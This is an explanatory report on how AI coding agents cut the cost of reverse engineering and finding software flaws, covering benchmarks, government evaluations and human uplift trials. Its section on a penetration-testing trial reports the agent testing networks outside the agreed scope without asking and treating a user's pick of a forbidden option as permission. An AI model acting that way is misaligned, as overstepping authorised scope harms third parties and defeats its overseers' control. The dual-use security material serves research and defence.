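# AI coding agents and the falling cost of reverse engineering and finding software flaws

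## What is a coding agent, and what does finding a software flaw involve?

A coding agent is an AI system that can read files, run programs, see the results and decide on its next step, repeating this until it finishes a task or gives up. Technology companies built coding agents to help people write software, but the same abilities make them useful for studying software that someone else wrote, including finding mistakes that put its users at risk. Early in 2026, a man who wanted to steer his robot vacuum with a game controller used a coding agent to work out how it communicated with its maker's servers, and found that he could also reach thousands of strangers' vacuums. Such work used to require a specialist, and *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), a study of twelve security professionals, linked a chronic shortage of such specialists to gaps in software testing.

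### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

Suppose a gym installs electronic lockers. Each member picks a code, but every locker of that model also opens to a test code that the factory forgot to remove. The leftover code is a vulnerability, or flaw, which is a mistake in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working way to use the vulnerability, in this case typing in the test code. A proof of concept is a demonstration done only to show that the flaw is real, such as a member opening her own locker with the test code in front of the manager. Until the manufacturer has a fix, the flaw is a zero-day. The fix, a small piece of new software that deletes the test code, is a patch. Once the flaw is listed in the public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, it has a CVE number, so gyms, security firms and the manufacturer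 can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The CVE Program, which keeps the catalogue, had more than 400 partner organisations in 40 countries when it turned 25.

Professionals define "vulnerability" differently. *Software Vulnerability*, by the US standards body NIST, limits the term to weaknesses in code. *Vulnerability*, by CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of reported flaws, also covers problems caused by design decisions, settings and unexpected interactions between systems. A locker with faultless code but a badly chosen setting would have a vulnerability only under the second definition. The consequences of a vulnerability range from a stranger reading private data to physical damage and injury.

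"Zero-day" also has a narrower sense, which Google's threat analysts use in *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026). They count a flaw only if attackers used it before a patch was public, and they found 100 such flaws in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The wider sense includes any flaw that still lacks a fix, whether or not anyone has attacked it, and nobody can count those.

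A patch protects only the people who install it. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *How updates secure your device (ITSAP.10.096)*, organisations should test a patch before installing it because it can interfere with other programs, and makers stop issuing patches for old devices.

All of this knowledge is dual-use: the same finding helps both the person who fixes a flaw and the person who abuses it. A manufacturer needs to know that its factory code opens every locker, but a thief could use that information too. Finders therefore usually tell the maker privately first, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Repairs can also reveal a flaw. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, written for people who maintain freely shared software, warns that an observant attacker may spot the flaw if the project tests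 its patch in public. AI tools can likewise be used for repair or attack. *Frontier AI* (2026), guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, says that some organisations now scan their own code with AI so that they can repair it, while attackers increasingly use AI to discover and exploit flaws.

### Working from the finished product

Programmers write source code, which people can read because it has meaningful names, an orderly structure and often comments explaining why a step is there. A compiler translates source code into machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor carries out, and many manufacturers ship only the machine code. Reverse engineering means figuring out how a product works from the finished product, without its source code or design documents.

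One of the main tools of reverse engineering is the decompiler, which tries to turn machine code back into something like source code. *SoK* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 62 papers and software projects that apply language models to reverse engineering, calls decompiled code notoriously imprecise. The code often has the wrong data types, jumps from place to place where the original had a clear structure, and uses names like var1 and var2. A line that a programmer wrote as "if the battery is below the minimum, return to the dock" might come back as "if var1 is less than var2, run function 417". The logic is still there, but the reader has to work out from the rest of the program what var1 measures.

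Reverse engineering takes time. *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (Votipka, Rabin and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which people needed 39 minutes on average to answer common questions about pieces of decompiled code less than 150 lines long. The 16 experienced reverse engineers observed in the paper's own study had spent from several hours to weeks on the programs they demonstrated. Some software makers also deliberately scramble their code or add checks that make the program harder to observe as it runs.

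Much of what a connected product does happens on computers that its maker runs, and the owner has no copy of that software to decompile. The owner can instead study the messages that the device or its phone app exchanges with those servers, and infer what input the servers require and what they send back. A message from a robot vacuum might contain the machine's serial number, some proof of who owns it and a request for the map of a floor. A researcher would want to know whether the server checks the proof. Half of the reverse engineers in the 2019 study used tools that record network traffic or changes to files. Sometimes reverse engineers deduce that such messages exist before seeing them. One participant noticed that a trial version of a program had nowhere to type an access code, and concluded that it must be checking the licence with a server.

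### The stages of the search

*A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery* (Votipka, 2020) describes the whole search in more detail than any other account from before coding agents. It draws on interviews with 15 hackers, here meaning people who look for flaws in finished software, often for pay and with permission, and 10 testers, who check their employer's software for faults of every kind. Both groups described much the same process, which somewhat surprised the interviewers. They get oriented, understand the code, suspect a flaw, confirm it, judge its severity and report it, often moving back and forth between the middle steps.

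Getting oriented means looking up earlier bugs in the product, the age of its code and the ready-made components inside it. With a compiled program there may be little to look up, so 15 of the 16 reverse engineers began by listing the readable text in the file and the standard functions the program calls. The list is easy to produce, but they needed experience to know which entries deserved attention.

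Understanding the code required fluency in programming and, for compiled products, some knowledge of machine instructions. Good reverse engineers looked for familiar patterns instead of reading line by line, and much of the skill was knowing what to skip. One of them, studying a malicious program, saw the addresses of three famous websites followed by commands to connect to each, and recognised a routine that checks whether the computer is online. Seven of the ten testers had an easier route because they could talk to the developers, which none of the hackers reported doing.

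Next, the searcher looks for places where an outsider can feed information into the program, and for inputs the program might mishandle. Experience mattered most at this stage. Most participants kept a list, on paper or in their heads, of every kind of vulnerability they had seen, and checked each new program against it. Only the more experienced participants thought of indirect inputs, such as data that a program fetches from the user's social media page. One hacker spent a summer on a complex program and found nothing. After reading bug reports about similar programs, he returned to it and found a vulnerability in about a month.

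Many suspicions turn out to be wrong, so confirming them is a separate stage. Thirteen of the 16 reverse engineers tested their ideas by running the program under chosen conditions, usually in a debugger, which can pause a program and show what is in its memory. Another participant suspected that a program could read a piece of memory before anything was written there. He followed all four routes through the relevant function and found no flaw, because two wrote to the memory first and the other two shut the program down before it read the memory. Even a real malfunction may be harmless. *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, by Nosco, Marrero and colleagues, treats a bug as a vulnerability once someone proves that an attacker could exploit it. That proof can take anything from running the program once more to building a complex test system.

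Severity depends on who can reach the flaw and what they gain by it. A factory code that works only when typed at the locker is a nuisance for one gym at a time, but if it also worked over the internet, the manufacturer would have an emergency. To judge severity, testers and hackers had to know how people use the product and have some practice in thinking like an attacker. They also needed this judgment for the last stage, writing a persuasive report. All ten testers and 12 of the 15 hackers stressed the need to explain why a flaw was worth fixing. One tester, arguing for a quick repair, described an earlier attack that had used the same type of flaw.

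Automation before 2025 helped with parts of this. The best-known tool is the fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. People still had to prepare each program and interpret the crashes. Nosco and colleagues, most of them in the US armed forces, sorted their staff by how much of that work they could do. An apprentice has a general computing background and can run existing tools. A journeyman can modify a program so that the tools work on it. A master builds new tools. Advancing through these levels, they wrote, can take years of effort and coaching, although they also found apprentices who completed every stage of finding flaws in suitable software.

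### Who counts as a non-expert

A non-expert is a person without training or work experience in security research. This includes people who have never written code as well as many professional programmers. In studies, "novices" can refer to either group, which matters when interpreting the results.

Votipka's thesis has some evidence on why a good programmer may still be a beginner at security. It comes from a contest in which teams wrote programs knowing that security would count towards their score. Among 94 entries, careless slips were the least common source of vulnerabilities. Misunderstandings of security concepts were far more common, and in 45% of the projects the team had not attempted some of the less obvious protections. Several teams, for example, encrypted data so that outsiders could not read it but did nothing to detect whether outsiders had changed it.

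The testers whom Votipka interviewed as non-experts were professionals who had come across vulnerabilities at work, so they were much more experienced than a curious device owner. They rated their own skill at finding flaws at 2.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.5 for the hackers. The groups differed mostly in exposure, since testers knew the flaws of one or a few products, while hackers had seen many kinds of flaws in many places.

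People with no security background have always found some flaws by accident. CERT/CC counts it as a form of discovery when an alert user notices that something seems out of place. Without help, though, such a user could seldom confirm that it was a flaw.

### How a coding agent works

For several years, people used "agent" to mean many different things. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) settled on this one: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots. The tools are ordinary programs that the model can call to search files or run code. The loop is meant to end when the goal is reached.

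*How Claude Code works*, a guide by the AI company Anthropic to its own coding agent, divides the loop into three phases: gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. If a user asks Claude Code to repair a program that is failing its tests, the agent might run the tests, read the error messages, find and read the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. If a test still fails, the agent starts another round from the new error message. An agent may chain dozens of such actions, and the user can interrupt at any point.

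With a plain chatbot, the person has to carry out this loop. According to Anthropic's guide, a model without tools can only respond with text. Somebody who asks a chatbot why a program crashes gets an explanation and perhaps some suggested code. They must then decide where the code goes, run it, work out which part of the output matters and paste that back into the conversation. The copying and pasting is a chore for an experienced programmer, but a beginner often gets stuck at this stage because choosing what to run and what to look at takes skill.

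The loop also looks a lot like the middle of a search for flaws, where a person reads some code, suspects a flaw, runs the program to check, and uses the result to decide what to read next. A coding agent can attempt this without special security tools because it was built to read code and run programs.

A coding agent's record of earlier steps serves as its short-term memory. When that record grows too long, Claude Code replaces it with a summary, which can lose detailed instructions from early in the session. Settings control what the agent may do without asking. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before changing it, so the user can undo an edit, but it cannot undo actions that affect a remote system, such as a database or a company's server.

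## Which parts of security research do coding agents make cheaper?

Coding agents save the most time on reading unfamiliar code, setting up tools and trying out ideas. They save less time on confirming suspected flaws, because many of the flaws they report are harmless or don't exist, and someone has to sort through them. During 2026 agents began to do part of that sorting too, and the strongest models can now carry out some investigations from start to finish on their own.

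### The work, stage by stage

A user can point an agent at a program and ask what a particular function does, and the agent can search the rest of the program before it answers. This is harder when the finished program lacks the names that a compiler can leave in it. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of removing those names. The team, which included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, spent more than 5,000 hours building a test around 19 new programs, so that none could have been in a model's training data. Without the names, the four weakest models lost between 50% and 71% of their score, while the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did not fall.

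Some of the tasks resembled the robot vacuum case. The agent received a compiled program and five partial recordings of its network traffic. It had to work out the message format well enough to hold a full exchange with the server. GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both averaged almost five points out of six.

The user still has to know whether the agent has understood the code. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) divided reverse engineering into eight stages and recorded how far agents got on 88 puzzle programs, each containing a secret phrase. On the hard puzzles, agents usually identified the file type and laid out the program's structure, but got stuck working out what the code did. Longer runs and bigger budgets fixed only 10% to 15% of the failures. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex completed the largest share of the stages but solved the fewest puzzles. The study tested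 older models, none later than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that the gap has narrowed considerably since.

Setting up tools such as fuzzers used to take up much of a specialist's time. *Patch the Planet* (2026) is an OpenAI project to help maintainers of open-source software. In it, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits had GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, build a complete fuzzing lab. The engineers set the goals and refined the instructions, while the agent chose where to extend the tests and which results were too weak to pursue. The agent finished in less than a day. Trail of Bits, OpenAI's partner in the project, estimates that building the same lab by hand would ordinarily take at least several weeks, but nobody timed a team doing it.

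Agents also reduce the work needed to test ideas that are probably wrong. Two programs that follow the same technical standard should respond to the same input in the same way, so a difference between them may point to a bug. Comparing programs this way is an old technique, but someone has to write the code that connects each one to a common test. When OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote that code, engineers had results within days instead of weeks or months.

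The engineers also automated the checklist of known flaw types that experienced hackers keep. The Trail of Bits system reads old CVE entries, identifies the type of mistake in each one, and searches other software for the same type. It found many additional issues.

Agents can run a program to test whether a suspected flaw is real, but they often get this wrong. GPT-5.5-Cyber flagged hundreds of possible security issues in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and automatically produced working demonstrations for 32 of them. OpenAI acknowledges that the project as a whole produced many false positives, meaning reported flaws that are not real. Engineers therefore reviewed every finding before it reached a maintainer. They reproduced the evidence, removed duplicates, reassessed the severity and compared each finding with the project's documentation. They checked the documentation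 because a reported flaw might be in a function that only a trusted administrator can reach, and so let nobody do anything they couldn't already do.

The last stage is the report, ideally with a suggested fix. Agents were good at fixes early on. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 40 flaws for which companies and projects had paid rewards. In May 2025, Claude Code repaired 87.5% of the flaws it was shown and exploited 57.5%, while Codex repaired 90% and exploited 32.5%. An agent can also draft the text of a report in minutes, but judging how much the flaw matters was always the difficult part. Agents write just as fluently about flaws that do not exist, and such false reports have become a burden for maintainers.

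### What a confirmed flaw costs

A simple model shows where the money goes:

Cost per confirmed flaw = (a + n × t × w) / (n × p)

Here a is the cost of the agent's run, n is the number of suspected flaws it returns, t is the hours a person needs to check one, w is that person's hourly wage, and p is the share of suspected flaws that are real. The top of the fraction is the total spending and the bottom is the number of real flaws.

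In a hypothetical example, one agent run costs $20 and returns 10 suspected flaws, a quarter of them real. Checking each one takes two hours at $50 an hour. The total is $1,020, or $408 for each of the 2.5 real flaws, and only $8 of that is for the search. A free agent would lower the cost per real flaw to $400, while cutting the checking time to 12 minutes would lower it to $48. Checking makes up most of the cost in this example, so better filtering would save the user far more than a cheaper model.

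Figures published in 2026 by Forescout, a company that sells security products, show how filtering can reduce the number of alerts left to check by hand. Its researchers ran a set of cooperating agents on OpenNDS, software that provides login pages for Wi-Fi networks. The agents and their scanning tools raised 72 alerts, discarded 66 as false and reported the other six. The researchers then gave another agent a running copy of OpenNDS to experiment on, and it helped them reject four of the six. The other two were real, previously unknown flaws. At the invented rate of two hours per alert and $50 an hour, checking all 72 alerts by hand would have cost $3,600 per real flaw. Checking six would have cost $300 per real flaw, and checking the final two $100.

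This kind of filtering can't recover flaws that the first scan misses. Claude Opus 4.6, given a single prompt, had already found a serious flaw in OpenNDS that the more elaborate set of agents missed. Forescout's staff had also missed it when they examined the software by hand.

When agents do nearly all the checking, its cost becomes part of a, the price of the run. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes a system that searched the Linux kernel, validated what it found and wrote patches. One run confirmed 948 flaws that let an ordinary user of a computer take full control of it, and the model usage cost $1.2 million. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, put this at about $1,280 per flaw, with a model that OpenAI had not released. If a person then spent two hours on each flaw at $50 an hour, that would add only $100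 per flaw. Checking by hand is therefore not always the largest cost, but it is when a cheap run produces a long list of unverified suspicions, which is what a beginner with an ordinary subscription is likely to get.

The formula also assumes that the checker reaches the right answer, and it counts only the finder's spending. If the finder sends all ten suspicions unchecked to a volunteer maintainer, the finder spends $20 and the maintainer does the 20 hours of work.

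### What models do without help

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' security skills since 2023. It sorts its shorter tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the lowest level as suited to a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst who knows little about security. Apprentice tasks require roughly one to three years in the field, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten.

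AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that success on apprentice tasks rose from under 9% in late 2023 to 50% for the best models by October 2025. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete any expert task at all. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of AISI's results on the blog appsecadventures.

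AISI also measures progress by task length, meaning how long a task would take a human expert. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI thought this length was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold per year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth per year, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months for the period since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

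Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then clearly beat the faster trend. Both succeeded nearly every time at the longest tasks, which take an expert 8 to 12 hours, so AISI's method could no longer measure their limit. Only six tasks are that long, and few of them have been timed with human experts. On the other hand, AISI limits how much text a model may process per task, which lowers the scores.

AISI tests agents on longer tasks using cyber ranges, simulated company networks that an agent has to break into step by step. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, covers the hardest so far, which has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every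 completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The article adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup mistake gave the model a head start.

Forescout's comparison of 2025 with 2026 also shows rapid progress, although its headline figures exaggerate it. In 2025 the company tested 50 models, of which 55% failed to find simple flaws and 93% failed to produce a working exploit. In 2026 it tested eight. All eight found the flaws, four produced an exploit for the easier of two practice programs, and two of those four, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, also produced one for the harder program. But the 2025 group included models sold on criminal forums, which did badly, while the company chose the 2026 group from models that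 had led earlier or scored well elsewhere. It also used agents in 2026 instead of chatbots, which had needed a person to carry out each step.

The practice programs were much easier than real software. Forescout's staff already knew of a serious flaw in an older version of OpenNDS, and they gave each of the eight models five attempts at that version. Only three models found a real flaw of the kind requested in any attempt, and all eight reported a false one at least once. Kimi K2.5, which had produced both exploits, reported only false flaws in all five attempts.

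Prices vary even more than abilities. Every Forescout test task cost less than $0.70 with DeepSeek 3.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. On tasks that the models solved every time, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. In July 2026, AISI judged the best open-weight models to be four to seven months behind the leading closed ones.

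### Where agents did poorly, and what has changed

Until recently, heavily disguised code stopped almost every agent. Spence and colleagues built 44 protections like those commercial software makers and criminals use to hide how a program works, and applied them to some of their test programs. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 5.33 points out of six on the unprotected versions and 0.32 on the protected ones. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 4.69 to 2.50. GPT-6 Astra lost only 0.10 points, though it cost about one and a half times as much per point.

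The table gives the overall results for the public versions of five models. The percentages leave out runs that produced no result to grade.

| Model | Fully solved | Average cost per program | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.3% | $13.50 | 18 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | $42.50 | 88 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 26.9% | $34.70 | 123 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | $23.60 | 81 minutes |
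| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.8% | $0.50 | 61 minutes |

The programs averaged about 17,000 lines of source code, more than a hundred times the length of the decompiled pieces that took human readers 39 minutes in the earlier experiment. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but the strongest agent is clearly working with far more code than those readers were.

Choosing the right answer is still a problem. In a separate test without safety restrictions or a spending limit, GPT-6 Astra made four attempts at each of the 262 versions of the programs, and at least one attempt was fully correct for 99.2% of them. For 69 versions, however, some attempts were right and others wrong. Spence and colleagues had an automatic grader to tell them apart. Someone investigating a real product would not, and would have to spend time checking the answers, which the cost model counts as checking time.

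Many models still struggle to attack websites and online services when they cannot see the source code. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026), a ranking by a company that sells practice environments for training AI, tests agents on 100 private sites. A site counts as solved only if the agent proves every step from the first break to the full attack. On 25 November 2026, the leader, Claude Opus 5, had solved 22. The ranking may not reflect the best agents can now do, because GPT-6 Astra, which leads the reverse-engineering results by a wide margin, was not among the top five.

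Another open question is whether these results hold for larger programs. Large commercial products can have millions of lines of code, far more than any of the programs that Spence and colleagues wrote. OpenAI's run on the Linux kernel shows that agents can find flaws at that scale, but the kernel's source code is public.

### Why a benchmark score does not show what a non-expert can achieve

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, such as AISI's shorter security tasks. The tasks at AISI's "technical non-expert" level are ones that such a person could solve without AI. A model's success on all of these tasks, or all the expert ones, shows what it can do when AISI's specialists set it up and run it, not what a non-expert could do with it.

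The instructions and tools around a model make a large difference. When AISI improved them for one model, the model reached the same success rate while processing about 13% as much text as before. A beginner would probably start with a setup closer to the original.

Benchmarks also remove the decisions that beginners find hardest. The agent receives a target, a goal and usually the assurance that a solution exists, and a grader decides whether it succeeded. The owner of a robot vacuum has none of these, and might ask the agent about the wrong part of the product, give up before it reaches the flaw, or believe a false result. A search that finds nothing can also be misleading. In four of its five attempts on OpenNDS, GPT-5.3-Codex found no flaw that met the instructions, although Forescout knew there was one.

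Some tests use models the public cannot use. AISI disabled the Astra models' security safeguards for its hardest range, and OpenAI has not released the model that searched the Linux kernel. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refused so many of the reverse-engineering tasks that Spence and colleagues could grade only 181 of 262 runs, though none of the tasks involved building an exploit.

Familiar material can also inflate scores. Benkraouda and colleagues found that models could give the answers to some well-known puzzles from the description alone, without opening the program. Spence and colleagues found a similar effect when they changed about 200 lines of a widely used compression program. GPT-5.6 Sol solved every version for around $2 in ten minutes, but a newly written program for the same kind of task took about $31 and an hour and a half. Coding agents may therefore help a beginner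 much more with a gadget that runs on common open-source parts than with one that runs on the maker's own code.

A score can also understate what a person and an agent achieve together. In Forescout's 2025 tests, a researcher working step by step with Gemini 2.5 Pro got a working exploit for the harder program. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, failed on the same program when it worked alone, sometimes because it stopped to fix a small typing error and then abandoned its plan. Forescout suggests that a person would have steered it back to the plan.

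Forescout concludes that the best models put exploits within reach of inexperienced attackers. It wrote the agents' instructions to imitate such an attacker, but its own researchers ran the agents and judged the results. Trials with human participants would be needed to show whether real beginners could do the same.

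## How much do they help a beginner, and how much an expert?

In trials using AI models from 2024 and 2025, beginners understood code faster with AI but seldom completed more attacks. In a 2026 trial, experienced security testers with a coding agent found almost three times as many flaws as similar testers without one. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which complete beginners used an agent with a model from mid-2026 or later, so any estimate of what they gain today rests on indirect evidence.

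Researchers call this gain uplift, meaning how much better a person does with AI than a similar person does without it. They typically measure it with a randomised controlled trial (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigns people to work with or without AI, so the two groups should otherwise be similar on average. If 30% of the people with AI finish a task and 20% of those without it do, the uplift is ten percentage points.

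### Whole attacks with a chatbot

RAND, a non-profit research organisation, ran such a trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people attempted challenges in network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. Some were novices and others had technical backgrounds, some of them in cybersecurity. Half could use leading models of the time as chatbots: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

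The challenges formed three attack chains, each a sequence of tasks that make up a full attack. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

Most of the differences in completion were not statistically significant, meaning chance could plausibly have produced them. This doesn't show that AI made no difference, because the groups were small. If the 157 people were split evenly by skill level and by whether they had AI, each group had about 40. At that size, the margin of error on an 18-point difference is around 20 points either way, so the true gain for novices could be close to zero or about twice the measured gain.

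Beginners gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave beginners some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than simply making them better at every task.

Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. Neither speedup was statistically significant, and both figures exclude people who didn't finish. If AI enabled some slower people to finish, including their times would understate the speedup.

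The models' safeguards also hindered participants. The models refused at least one query from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. A model that refused fewer queries might have helped them more.

### Understanding a program

The gain for beginners was clearer in reverse engineering. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, presented in February 2026, Basque, Doria and colleagues observed 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts working on two small programs. Each person was randomly assigned one program to study with AI and studied the other without it. They worked in a decompiler and were not allowed to run the programs. The AI tool had a chat box and menu options for summarising code, suggesting names and looking for vulnerabilities. It used GPT-4o or other models from the same period.

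Participants then explained in writing how someone could read a secret file that the program protected. Two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8. A participant's "understanding rate" was this score divided by the minutes spent.

With AI, the novices' average rate, measured in points per minute, rose by about 98% and no longer differed significantly from the experts' rate, which barely improved. A novice could double this rate by learning the same amount in half the time. Without AI, the novices averaged 3.12 out of eight points for understanding, and the experts averaged 4.79.

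These novices were also more experienced than a curious device owner. They averaged about two years of reverse-engineering experience, compared with six for the experts. Basque and colleagues recruited them mainly through personal and professional contacts, and wanted people who had already used AI for this kind of work.

The AI was best at recognising standard routines, such as common methods of encrypting or compressing data. It named 85% of these correctly, compared with 66% for people. Experts with AI worked through four of the standard routines more than twice as fast, but took at least three times as long on two routines written specially for the test. Those slowdowns may help explain why experts gained so little overall.

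AI also misled some participants. Three reported a nonexistent memory flaw because the AI had suggested it, and they spent at least 231% more time than average on the relevant code. People who used the vulnerability search more tended to understand the program less, though they may have turned to it because they were already struggling. Mistakes overall were no more common with AI. Ten explanations written with it misdescribed the program, the same number as without it.

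The names and comments that people wrote themselves were measurably linked to how well they understood the code, but the many that the AI added were not. Basque and colleagues suspect this is because choosing a name forces a person to decide what a piece of code does. A beginner who lets the AI label everything may therefore end up with tidier code without understanding it any better.

### Finding flaws with an agent

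*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) studied people using a coding agent for a more open-ended job. Its 40 participants carried out a penetration test, an authorised mock attack on a network. The researchers paired them by experience and randomly chose one person in each pair to use the agent. Everyone had eight hours and a separate copy of the same practice network, which had a public-facing area and three internal networks behind it.

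The agent was Claude Code, running the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which Yu and colleagues chose partly because it seldom refused requests during authorised testing. All the participants had done penetration tests before. Thirteen of the 20 pairs had sustained or extensive experience, and only one pair was in the lowest category, which still required practical project work. The trial therefore shows what an agent does for people who already know the job.

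Security experts checked every reported finding and scored it from one point, for a minor piece of information, to eight, for complete control of a system.

| Result | With the agent | Without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of confirmed findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Average number of systems with a finding | 5.70 | 2.55 |
| People with a finding on an internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
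| People who tested something out of scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Total out-of-scope actions | 505 | 8 |

The person with the agent scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. Model usage cost roughly $7.50 per participant, about 5% of what each was paid.

However, the best individual score, 158, came from someone working without the agent. The best score with it was 135. People without the agent also found 16 flaws, one of them critical, that no agent user found. Agent users tended to look in the same places. Of the 13 who reached an internal network, 12 got in through the same application. Two people without the agent got in by another route, which no agent user managed to exploit.

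Four people accounted for 87% of the agent group's out-of-scope actions, but the problem was widespread. All 20 had told the agent at the start which systems it could test. In one case, the agent began testing a neighbouring network it had discovered, without asking. In another, it suggested testing a forbidden network and treated the participant's selection of that option as permission. Experienced testers missed these breaches or let them happen, and a beginner would probably be less likely to notice them.

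The agent also made more work for the experts checking the results, mainly because its users submitted almost three times as many claimed findings, 411 compared with the other group's 139. The experts rejected 25.5% of the agent users' findings and, judging by the other group's confirmed total, about 19% of that group's.

Yu and colleagues also let the agent work alone for the same length of time. It found 22 real flaws and scored 76, more than the average person in either group, but never gained a foothold on an internal network. They take this as a sign that going deeper still requires a person. The evidence is weak, because the agent ran alone only once and seven of the 20 people who used it had no finding on an internal network either. The model was also far from the strongest available, as its results in the reverse-engineering tests by Spence and colleagues show.

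### What the person still has to do

People using the same agent got very different results. Two of Yu and colleagues' participants used about the same amount of model processing, but one intervened 14 times and scored 12, while the other intervened 83 times and scored 135. Across the group, people who intervened more tended to score higher, although users may also have more to respond to when the agent is making progress.

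The difference sometimes depended on whether a participant believed the agent. When the agent reported that it had exhausted every route, one participant asked it to search more widely, and it then reached the internal network. Another accepted a similar report and stopped. A third knew from experience that an attempt was taking too long and asked the agent to investigate, which led it to fix the problem. A beginner would have little basis for any of these decisions.

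*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied less experienced people. The 41 participants, nearly all university students, entered a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest, in which players solve security puzzles to find hidden phrases called flags. They had a chat assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 or Haiku 3.5. The study had no comparison group without AI, so it can show who did well with the assistant but not how much it helped them.

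Of the participants who knew little about security but had more experience with AI, 64% reached intermediate or high scores. Of those with little experience in either, 85% solved at most one puzzle. Tang and colleagues read this as a sign that skill with AI can partly make up for missing security knowledge. However, they measured AI experience by how many security puzzles a person had already solved with AI, so the first group also had more practice at security.

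The most common approach was to paste in the whole puzzle with an instruction like "solve this". Some of the weakest teams sent the same request again and again. These repeated requests worked 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices' requests overall. Participants also ran nearly everything the assistant suggested. They typically returned with the result within 23 seconds, and rejected under 1% of its commands after reading them. In effect, they were passing commands and results between the model and the computer, which a coding agent can do for itself.

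One participant with no security experience did much better by asking the assistant to explain things and using the answers to decide what it should do next. This participant solved several puzzles and came second among the complete beginners, but said the hardest part was not knowing what to ask.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) describes the experience of one first-time contestant, who was also one of the paper's two authors. She had about six years of IT experience and had taken one university course in security. Using an agent built for security work, mostly with Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7, she solved four of five puzzles from an Austrian national contest. She spent ten hours and 20 attempts on the fifth without solving it.

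She had found these contests intimidating because she did not know where to start. The agent gave her an overview of possible approaches and an order in which to try them. Afterwards she reported that she could do beginner-level tasks by herself. This is a single case with no comparison, so it can't show how much of this was due to the AI, but it fits the early-stage gains in RAND's trial.

Experience with AI made no difference in the study by Basque and colleagues, which seems to contradict the contest results. The results probably differ because the study's participants mostly chose from a menu of options with instructions the researchers had already written, while the contestants had to write their own. If so, tools that come with good instructions should help beginners more than a blank chat box does.

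### Do they level skills or widen the gap?

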